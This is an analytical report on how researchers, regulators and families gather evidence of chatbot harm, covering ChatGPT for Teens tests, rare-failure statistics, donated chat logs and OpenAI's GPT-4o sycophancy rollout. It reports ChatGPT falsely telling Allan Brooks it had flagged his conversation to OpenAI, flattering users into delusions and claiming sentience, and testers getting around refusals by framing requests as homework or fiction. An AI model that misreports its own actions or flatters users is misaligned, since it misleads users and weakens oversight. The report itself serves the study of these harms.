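Some test conversations need to be long. Common Sense Media concluded from an earlier assessment that AI "becomes less safe during extended conversations." But long conversations are hard to compare because each develops differently. Testers can write all the user's messages in advance, which may make the exchange stilted, or have another AI model play the user, which gives them less control.

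Because chatbots vary their answers, testers also need to repeat each prompt. For *Fake friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's API, the connection software developers use, and judged 638 of 1,200 answers harmful. The API lacks some of the ChatGPT app's protections, so the rate in the app may differ.

At least two people should grade each answer using written rules, without knowing which version of the product gave it. They should report how often their scores matched before they discussed them. Graders who know that an answer came from a supposedly safer version may see the improvement or failure they expect.

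Testers should record the model version, date, account type and settings. In *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, Quinn describes a comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o, with 120 prompts each. The researchers judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's. The difference is about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13, so GPT-5 may not have been worse.

Outsiders can check some of a company's promises without having to grade anything. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes how, in September 2025, researchers used an Irish teenager's account to report 20 harmful answers through OpenAI's form. They received one reply in two weeks.

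### ChatGPT for Teens before and after its launch

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and settings that the company turns on for accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts. The institute repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September, using more than 4,000 prompts in all.

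The Youth AI Safety Institute had outlined what it wanted to find out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which made it harder to choose questions afterwards to suit the results. It also showed OpenAI a draft and corrected factual errors, but gave the company no say over the conclusions.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. They chose 201. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* gives these results for accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent:

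| Share of the 201 answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

If the answers are independent, these changes have a margin of error of 6 to 9 points. The drop in answers naming a hotline is therefore slightly larger than chance would likely produce, while the drop in answers naming any resource could easily be noise. For prompts about depression, the share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, which is very hard to attribute to chance. For prompts about substance use, it rose from 4% to 58%.

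Clinicians who reviewed the answers thought that many were sound and that some had improved since July. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm. The institute still rated it an "unacceptable risk", mainly because it too often failed to direct a teenager in crisis towards help.

The comparison cannot show that the new teen settings caused these changes, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September. The institute acknowledges this limitation and says that it did not measure how well its graders agreed. Agreement matters little when graders check whether an answer names a hotline, but it matters more when they judge whether "I'm glad you told me" implies that a chatbot has feelings.

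The institute tested the alerts to parents in two ways. First, it created more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and had testers play four teenagers in crisis. One was a 16-year-old who hid her purging from her family. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. The disclosures were explicit from the start, but no parent account received an alert.

The other test used accounts on which testers had discussed sensitive topics for weeks. Before the launch, 990 prompts produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, 450 prompts on another account produced two more alerts, both within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

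OpenAI replied that the findings were inaccurate because most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The company had told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and it later added this to its help page. According to Tech Times UK, OpenAI said it needs the delay to check the parent's identity and avoid linking a teenager to the wrong adult or "even worse, a bad actor".

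The reason is sensible, and the delay may explain some of the missing alerts. But the institute said that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours and still produced none. The delay should also have been public from the start, because a parent who linked the accounts one evening could have gone to bed believing that the alerts were on.

OpenAI's written promises are narrower than a parent might assume. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) states that parents "may be notified" in "rare cases", after trained reviewers have looked at the conversation. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents would hear "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". The test results could support a charge that OpenAI's marketing misled parents, though they don't make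 its wording false. In August OpenAI said it was "adding" alerts about eating disorders, and these began working on 10 September. The institute found no message telling parents when new features went live.

OpenAI has also promised teenagers more frequent reminders to take a break after extended use. In nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, testers saw two reminders, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions split across several chats. A feature that works this way would pass a test that used one very long chat, but it would do little for a teenager who keeps opening new ones.

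The most serious gap may concern teenagers who register as adults. In its October 2025 document, OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 version when it was unsure of a user's age. Testers spent seven days posing as young adolescents on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts and told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version. OpenAI might need more than a week of use to predict an age reliably, but it should at least be unsure of a user's age when the user claims to be 13.

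ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it assesses. This funding would be a stronger reason to distrust a favourable verdict than a harsh one.

### Four linked accounts in four countries

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, called the Center for Countering Digital Hate until that year, published *Safety Not Found*, a test of four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada. According to *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026), the researchers linked each account to a parent's and waited at least a day. From 13 to 16 October they asked each account the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation for every question.

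The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful, or 41%. They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often presenting the question as homework or fiction, and obtained harmful answers in another 49, bringing the total to 98 of 120, or 82%. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through, and the researchers counted that account's unfinished attempts as safe.

The 41% is less precise than 120 answers would suggest, because there were only 30 different questions. If the four accounts tended to give similar answers to each question, the margin of error could be as wide as 18 points.

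These results seem to contradict the institute's finding that ChatGPT generally did not supply dangerous methods. Different test rules probably explain much of the gap. The center counted an answer as harmful if it contained enabling information, even alongside a warning or a crisis number, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026). The center also deliberately tried to get around refusals. Its second figure is therefore useful for judging how well the safeguards withstand a persistent teenager, but much less useful for judging how well they protect one who asks once and accepts the answer.

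The parents' accounts received three alerts, all about suicide and self-harm. The British account got one and the Irish account got two. In both countries, the first alert arrived within 15 minutes of the first questions on the subject. The American and Canadian accounts got none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days.

This casts doubt on both sides' explanations of the earlier test. The British and Irish accounts did not have weeks of sensitive history, so alerts do not always require that. The American and Canadian accounts had been linked for at least a day, so the three-hour delay cannot explain why they received no alert. OpenAI may have changed the system between September and October, or its human reviewers may have judged similar conversations differently. OpenAI could tell from its logs whether its systems flagged the American and Canadian accounts and whether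 a reviewer decided against an alert.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the center does not apply its method consistently across AI products. That is a fair objection to ranking ChatGPT below its competitors, but not to the complaint that ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 13-year-olds.

The center has an interest in the outcome. Its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The center also said that ChatGPT failed to notify parents "in almost all cases". That criticism is too strong, because the alerts are meant to respond to signs that a teenager is in danger, and a single question presented as homework may be a weak sign even when the answer is harmful.

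### How rare a failure can a test find?

The center's announcement of its results included the sentence "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." No test could show that a chatbot meets this standard. Suppose it gives a dangerous answer in a share *p* of a certain kind of conversation. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

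(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

*p* is the upper 95% confidence bound, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent gives a sense of what such rates could mean in practice. If each had one conversation of that kind a week, a clean test would leave these possibilities open:

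| Test conversations with no failure | Failure rate could still be | People given a dangerous answer each week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 120,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |

The calculation assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Running one prompt 3,000 times measures that prompt's failure rate precisely but shows almost nothing about the others.

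Simulated users make it practical to test for rare harms. If investigators sampled real users at random, they would need about 2,000 for a 95% chance of including one with signs of suicidal planning. If ChatGPT gave dangerous answers to one in 1,000 people with such signs, investigators would need to sample about two million users for the same chance of finding a dangerous answer.

But simulated users can't show how many people a product harms. That number depends on four quantities:

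people harmed = users × share in danger × rate of dangerous answers to them × share harmed by such an answer

Outside tests can estimate only the third. Estimating the fourth would require following real people over time. OpenAI can estimate the second from its users' conversations, as it did in 2025, though it cautioned that signs of suicidal planning are so rare that small changes in method can change the result considerably.

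In the same announcement, OpenAI said its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, and some of the failures may have been minor, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would be wrong.

A small test is much better at disproving a promise than at proving safety. If twelve linked accounts disclose a crisis and none produces an alert, the chance of an alert is probably below about 22%, so the alerts are unreliable. This holds only if all twelve accounts could have produced one. If only four had been linked for long enough, the chance could be as high as 53%. The institute could largely settle its dispute with OpenAI by publishing how long each account had been linked.

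### Permission to test

Testers need accounts to run thousands of conversations, and a developer can close those accounts. OpenAI's terms of use require accurate registration details and forbid bypassing its safeguards. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old breaks the first rule, and one who disguises a refused question as homework may break the second. When OpenAI paused the Irish account, a safeguard was probably working properly, but the pause also cut part of the test short.

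Companies have reasons for such rules, since a researcher trying to get instructions for self-harm looks much like someone who wants to use them. But the rules also give a company power over its critics. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising, saying their methods endangered users' privacy.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and independent reviewers would help decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. The reviewers would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers. However, a law would be more dependable than a voluntary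 promise, which a company could withdraw after an embarrassing study.

Protecting researchers from bans would not give them the developer's records. The Youth AI Safety Institute has asked OpenAI for access to products before release, data for building better tests, and the results of OpenAI's internal assessments. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute already test some models before release by agreement with developers, but they focus on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

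### Evaluations, incident reports and audits required by law

New laws give officials access that outside researchers lack, but mostly for dangers other than those in the teen account tests.

| Law | Harms covered | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: evaluations of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Breaches of the Act, and large-scale risks to health, safety, rights or society | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
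| California's SB 53: incident reports since January 2026 | Harm from catastrophic risks, deaths or injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and some deception of developers by models | The state's emergency office, with an anonymised annual summary for the public |
| New York's RAISE Act: incident reports from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same kinds of incident | A state oversight office |

The European Commission has the broadest powers. It can demand access to a model, test it and fine the provider. It could examine how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers if the risk was large enough in scale, but it does not have to publish the full evaluation.

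The American incident reports are quicker and narrower. Developers have 15 days to report in California and will have 72 hours in New York. Neither state's law would normally require a report of a teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and SB 53's whistleblower protections would not normally cover it either. The reports also depend on the developer to recognise an incident and classify it correctly.

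Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year. The law resembles those in California and New York, so the audits will probably focus on catastrophic risks too. An auditor with access to internal records, like the auditor in Meta's settlement, could check whether a developer's tests match its public claims. How much this helps parents or researchers will depend on what the auditor has to publish.

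Another California law, SB 243, deals more directly with the harms that the teen account tests examined. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, their operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the figures, but they will be easy to misread because a developer can raise its count by referring people who don't need help. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 answers about attention deficit disorder for which the psychiatrists thought none was needed. It also failed to give one in about a quarter of the cases in which they thought it should.

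## Evidence gathered by users and their families

Users and their families often know what a dangerous answer did to the person who read it, which simulated users cannot show. An exported chat history contains the messages and their dates, and the user, a parent or a partner can add whether the user stopped sleeping, lost a job or was hospitalized. The developer normally has the same messages but not the information about what happened afterward. Reporters may learn what happened but usually see only the messages that somebody chose to show them.

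### From dead cattle to a health study

People living with a harm have sometimes noticed it long before any institution measured it. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont bought part of the Tennant family's farm near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and later dumped waste there from a nearby plant. Type Investigations (2015) reports that a stream where Wilbur Tennant's cows drank turned black and smelly, and that hundreds of them died within a few years. In 1999 Tennant took his complaint to Rob Bilott, a lawyer who had until then defended large companies like DuPont.

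Tennant knew when and where his cattle had died, but not which chemicals were in the landfill. Bilott sued and obtained internal records, which showed that DuPont had found PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, in local tap water as early as 1984. According to *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009), the family settled confidentially in 2001, but by then the case had produced environmental data and alerted the neighbours. Thirteen people filed a second suit, which became a class action for everyone with contaminated drinking water. In November 2004, before any trial, DuPont agreed to a $107 million settlement that provided for water treatment and for three epidemiologists to decide whether PFOA had a "probable link" to any disease.

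The settlement also paid for a survey of 69,030 people in 2005 and 2006. Each received $150 for answering health questions and $250 for giving blood. About 80% of current residents took part, according to *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population*. Participants' average PFOA level was 500% higher than in a representative sample of Americans. The epidemiologists ran 11 studies over five years, and by 2012 they had found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer.

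Tennant's complaint led to this work but was not a substitute for it. The evidence was strong because the survey measured exposure in most of the population, including people who felt well and had no reason to complain. The case is also famous because Tennant's suspicion was correct. Many people who blame a local factory for an illness are wrong, and few journalists write about them.

### Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT

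Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Toronto with no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days in 2025 talking to ChatGPT, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The chatbot persuaded him that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He stopped believing this partly with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

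Brooks kept the conversation of more than a million words, and Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied it in full. Nolan (2025) describes Adler's findings in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. When Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, the chatbot told him it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later claimed to have submitted several critical flags. When Brooks asked for proof, it added that the conversation had automatically triggered a moderation alert, according to Wilkins in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs*.

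None of these claims were true. The log proves that ChatGPT made them but cannot prove them false, because any real flag would have been in OpenAI's systems. The claims were so insistent that Adler wondered whether ChatGPT had gained a new ability since he left the company. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

A chatbot's false claim to have filed a report can reduce what the company learns about a harm, since a user who believes it has less reason to write one. The claim was not a statement by OpenAI's managers, and nothing suggests that anyone there intended it. Brooks still sent OpenAI's support staff repeated accounts of his distress, with excerpts from the chat. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic, with advice such as how to change ChatGPT's personalisation settings. The exchange is evidence that OpenAI received a description of the harm, and of when it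 did, though it doesn't show that anyone above the support desk read it.

Adler also said that OpenAI already had classifiers, programs that label messages, that could detect that ChatGPT was agreeing with Brooks too much. If OpenAI ran them on this conversation, it failed to act on a warning, which is a more serious charge than failing to use an available safeguard. OpenAI replied that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. No one can use Brooks's log to check that improvement, because it ends before the changes.

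### Switching between models

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that a model they had not selected was answering some of their messages. They found its name in technical data that ChatGPT sends with each answer. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) contains 48 exchanges, some labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". In one exchange, Lex asked for a summary of the last reply, and the selected model answered. When Lex made the same request in another but added praise and called the chatbot "Nexus", a name Lex had given it, the safety model answered.

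The label is good evidence that switching happened. The evidence about what triggered it is much weaker, because Lex changed the praise and the name together, tested only one such pair and used another chatbot to parse the data. A proper test would have varied the praise and the name separately and sent each version 20 times in new conversations.

Lex accused OpenAI of hiding the system, which is only partly fair. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model (one that takes longer to work through its answer), whichever model the user had chosen. On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that ChatGPT switched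 models temporarily, for single messages, and would name the active model when asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The Decoder treats Turley's wording as an extension of the September policy. The wording was certainly broader than the example, but not clearly broader than the policy. The users' better complaint is that OpenAI did not mark the answers it had switched. Nield notes in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that people could not turn the system off or easily tell when it was active. The switching was an attempt to reduce harm, so the episode shows a company disclosing a real safety measure badly.

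By mid-December OpenAI had rolled back the automatic switching. Storyboard18 (2025) reports that the company considered its newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, good enough to handle sensitive conversations. In logs from the months when switching was active, a chat labeled "GPT-4o" may contain answers from another model. Asking ChatGPT which model was active is a poor check, because its statements to Brooks about its own abilities were false.

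### Support groups and complaints to the government

Brooks later became a moderator of a support group run by the Human Line Project. *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin) reports that Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, started the project in 2025 while a relative was in hospital after a breakdown. By January 2026 the group had around 200 members, made up of users and their friends and relatives. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed several of them. The group offers company rather than therapy, and members say they have talked some people out of ongoing delusions.

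The group also helps researchers find people whom no hospital or company has listed, but it has few resources. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that Brisson was funding it from his earlier businesses and thought he could continue for about another year and a half. If the project closes, somebody will have to take over its records.

Americans can also complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which the outlet obtained through a public records request. Many concerned deceptive practices, poor service or sexual content. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* covers complaints from a similar request, in which people described mental health crises involving ChatGPT.

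FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) contains the released text. One person alleges that OpenAI keeps data it claims to delete, and another that links for sharing chats exposed private conversations. The files are hard to use because lines break off in the middle of words. Two hundred complaints is also very few compared with the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025, probably because few users would think to write to the FTC about a chatbot.

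A complaint to the FTC shows when the government heard of a problem, but not when the company did. People who file one can establish both dates by also sending the developer a copy and keeping the reply.

### Studies of donated chats

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details first. The logs contained 391,562 messages, so the researchers had an AI model label each one for features such as delusional thinking or claims that the chatbot was conscious. The model agreed with the majority of human readers on 78% of a sample of 560 labels.

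The chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Two researchers manually checked every message that the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

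The paper gives two figures, 33% and 17%, for how often chatbots encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts. The 33% figure is probably correct, because one of the paper's charts gives 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot *discouraged* violence.

Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so they cannot estimate how many people who report harm were deluded. They also had no ordinary users for comparison, and some of the flattery may have been how ChatGPT talked to everyone at the time. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, but people already attached to a chatbot may both write such messages and talk for longer.

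Old logs can also help test new models. *DelusionEval* (2026) used transcripts from 18 users to prepare 677 conversation histories, each ending at a point where the chatbot had to reply, and compared current chatbots' replies with the originals. The current models still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals. This method partly makes up for the loss of GPT-4o, because its replies survive in the logs. But each log preserves only one reply at each point, and a new model has to continue a conversation that might have developed differently if that model had been used from the start.

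Written accounts are easier to collect than chat logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people submitted through the Human Line Project's website, 95 about themselves and 90 about someone else. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. More than half of the accounts mentioned isolation, and 17% mentioned a lost job. Four relatives or friends described a death by suicide.

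Nobody verified the accounts, and Morrin and colleagues call their work "preliminary signal detection" and make no claim about how common the harm is or what caused it. They also disclose interests on both sides, since Brisson is a co-author and two of the researchers receive OpenAI funding for other work.

The form's questions affected the results. Of the people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 9% of those who wrote about someone else. None of the 13 questions on the form for relatives and friends asks about earlier illness. A reader who saw only their accounts might wrongly conclude that nearly everyone had been healthy before using a chatbot.

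### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug regulators have worked with this kind of evidence for decades. Doctors and patients send them voluntary reports of suspected side effects, but the regulators don't know how many patients had the same problem and didn't report it. They therefore compare the reports with each other, and investigate if a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

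The usual measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Nobody seems to publish the figures needed to calculate it for chatbots, so the complaints below are invented.

| Complaints | About delusions | About anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | *a* = 30 | *b* = 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | *c* = 50 | *d* = 950 | 1,000 |

The ratio divides the share of Chatbot X's complaints that concern delusions by the same share for the other chatbots:

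[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (30/200) / (50/1,000) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

Delusions make up three times as large a share of complaints about X as of complaints about its competitors. These figures would easily meet a common drug safety rule, which treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three reports and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Investigators use a signal to decide where to look. They would next read the 30 complaints, remove duplicates, and check whether each person's trouble began after they started using X and eased after they stopped.

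The ratio cannot give a rate of harm because it doesn't include the number of users. Suppose X has 100 million users and all the other chatbots together have 20 million. X then has 0.3 complaints about delusions per million users and the others have 2.5, so X looks about eight times safer by that measure, despite its ratio of 3. Complaints per user are unreliable too, since users of one product may be more likely to complain than users of another.

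The ratio can also change while the harm stays the same. If X fixes its billing system and receives 100 fewer billing complaints, the share about delusions rises to 30 out of 100 and the ratio doubles to 6. If a newspaper story about X prompts 30 more people to report old cases, the original ratio rises from 3 to about 5.

The developer knows the number of users, which this evidence lacks, and can search all of its conversations for signs of the harm. Santa Clara University cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 of 800 million people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Like the company's figures on suicidal planning, the estimate doesn't show how often ChatGPT made matters worse. A study like the one in Parkersburg, which included people with no complaint, could help answer that.

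### Keeping a record that others can check

Users should export their chats as soon as they suspect a problem, because they may later lose access to the account, or delete painful conversations and regret it. The developer's export file is better than screenshots, which leave out the surrounding messages and are hard to analyse. Moore and colleagues had to exclude some logs, such as image files, that were difficult for a computer to read.

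The record should include the model's name, the date, any custom instructions and whether the chatbot could remember earlier chats. Moore and colleagues could not determine the model for nine of their 19 participants. It also helps to record whether the name comes from the menu, the technical data or the chatbot's own answer, because the switching in 2025 showed that these can differ.

Support groups could agree on one form with the same core questions for users and relatives. It should ask about earlier illness, medicines and drug use as well as the chatbot, even though the answers may help the company's defence. It should also ask when the harm began, because only 86 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed gave a usable date. Most of these dates fell in mid-2025, shortly after an update that OpenAI admitted had made GPT-4o too flattering. The timing fits the idea that the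 update did harm, but more people were using chatbots by then, and the form for submitting accounts went online that August.

Chats also contain private information about other people. Someone who asks a chatbot about a failing marriage may describe a spouse who never agreed to take part in research. The group should give researchers a copy with names, workplaces and other identifying details removed. It should keep the original file unchanged and encrypted, with a digital fingerprint made on the day of export. Families who are suing a developer should ask their lawyer before sharing anything.

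Rereading a log can be distressing, especially for someone who has recently recovered or whose child has died. A relative or volunteer can export and send the file so that the contributor doesn't have to open it. Contributors need to know that researchers may quote their messages, and they should be able to withdraw before publication.

### Who reports and who does not

Most people who send in reports have recognised a harm and blame the chatbot for it, so users who still believe a delusion are unlikely to report it. This may help explain why relatives and friends described a loss of insight more often than users did, by 38 percentage points, although relatives and friends may also write mainly about the worst cases.

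Other ways of collecting cases have different biases, so they are useful for comparison. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Those patients weren't recruited through an appeal for bad experiences, but all were already in psychiatric care. The Wall Street Journal examined 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online and found dozens with delusional claims, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. These figures don't give a rate across all ChatGPT conversations either, because people choose which chats to post.

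Publicity can make one case look like several. Brooks appears in newspaper articles, Adler's analysis and the OECD's database, and he is among the people suing OpenAI. Anyone adding up cases from these sources has to check names and dates to avoid counting him four times.

Even a complete chat log leaves out much of the user's life, and may not show that they had stopped taking medication, were using a second chatbot or had just lost a parent. Families often know such facts, and OpenAI can fairly raise them in its defence. An account that includes them is more believable than one that presents the chatbot as the only thing that changed.

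Some of the most attentive users are also strongly attached to the product. In *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a "profound trust and emotional bond" with GPT-4o and objects to its silent replacement by GPT-5. These users notice small changes in tone within hours, which is probably why users found the switching so quickly. But they may feel hurt by a safety measure, and may not report harm that could lead OpenAI to withdraw the model. Complaints could therefore rise just after a developer makes its chatbot safer, so investigators need to read them before treating the increase as evidence of harm.

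## Telling concealment from uncertainty or slow repair

The knowledge, statement and action test can distinguish a developer that is hiding a harm from one that has not understood it or is still working on a fix, but only if investigators know when the company learned each fact and when the public did. Records are unusually full for two AI cases, GPT-4o's flattery of OpenAI's users in 2025 and the break-ins by AI agents during security tests in 2026.

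### GPT-4o's flattery

In 2024, after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a humanlike voice, its safety researchers began to study the chatbot's effect on users' emotions. They worked with a team at MIT to analyse more than 4,000 survey responses and follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers published this finding in March 2025. They could not tell whether heavy use had caused these outcomes, because lonely people may simply chat for longer.

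The researchers thought of reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, according to three employees cited in a New York Times investigation, parts of which the MIT Media Lab republished. The idea made no progress for months.

Also in March, Sam Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it, according to the fuller version of the investigation in Khaleej Times.

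In April, OpenAI tested several candidate updates to GPT-4o by giving different versions to different users. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, and Altman announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

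Users immediately complained that it was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with whatever they said. On 28 April OpenAI began to restore the previous version, called GG, from late March.

| What happened in 2025 | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|
| March: the study with MIT links heavy use to worse outcomes | March 2025 |
| March: users' emails reach Altman | November 2025 |
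| April: some testers feel that HH is slightly off | 2 May 2025 |
| April: HH brings users back more often in the A/B test | November 2025 |
| Around April: staff open a Slack channel about sycophancy | November 2025 |
| October: the head of ChatGPT declares a "Code Orange" over competition | November 2025 |

OpenAI itself disclosed that some expert testers had sensed a problem before it launched the sycophantic update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that shape the model in training. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The usual tests gave good results, but none of those required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call" and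 promised to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics looked good.

This account is strong evidence against concealment of the HH failure. OpenAI published it a week after the release, before the families' lawsuits, and included an embarrassing fact that outsiders could not have known. The company also warned that such behaviour could affect mental health and make people too reliant on the chatbot.

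The New York Times investigation conflicts with OpenAI's account on one point. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI also acknowledged earlier discussions of the risk, and a chat channel is not a formal warning. The article places the channel before the release in its account but gives no date. If messages from before 25 April called HH sycophantic and reached the people who approved the launch, OpenAI's statement was at best misleading.

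OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Its own rules for the model discouraged it, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. But failing to run a test is carelessness, and would be concealment only if someone had avoided the test because they feared the result.

### After the rollback

The return to GG is harder to defend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* told users that they were back on a version with "more balanced behavior". But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further.

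The company's description was true if GG flattered people less than HH did. But someone who had missed Altman's post would have concluded that the problem was over. Adam Raine, whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide, died two weeks before HH came out, and Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion were in May, after the company withdrew HH. HH was the default for only a few days, so GG may well have done more harm.

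OpenAI's excuse that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress got weaker each month. The emails in March had given executives a reason to look, and the company already had the conversations. When it finally analysed a sample after August, it was able to estimate how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

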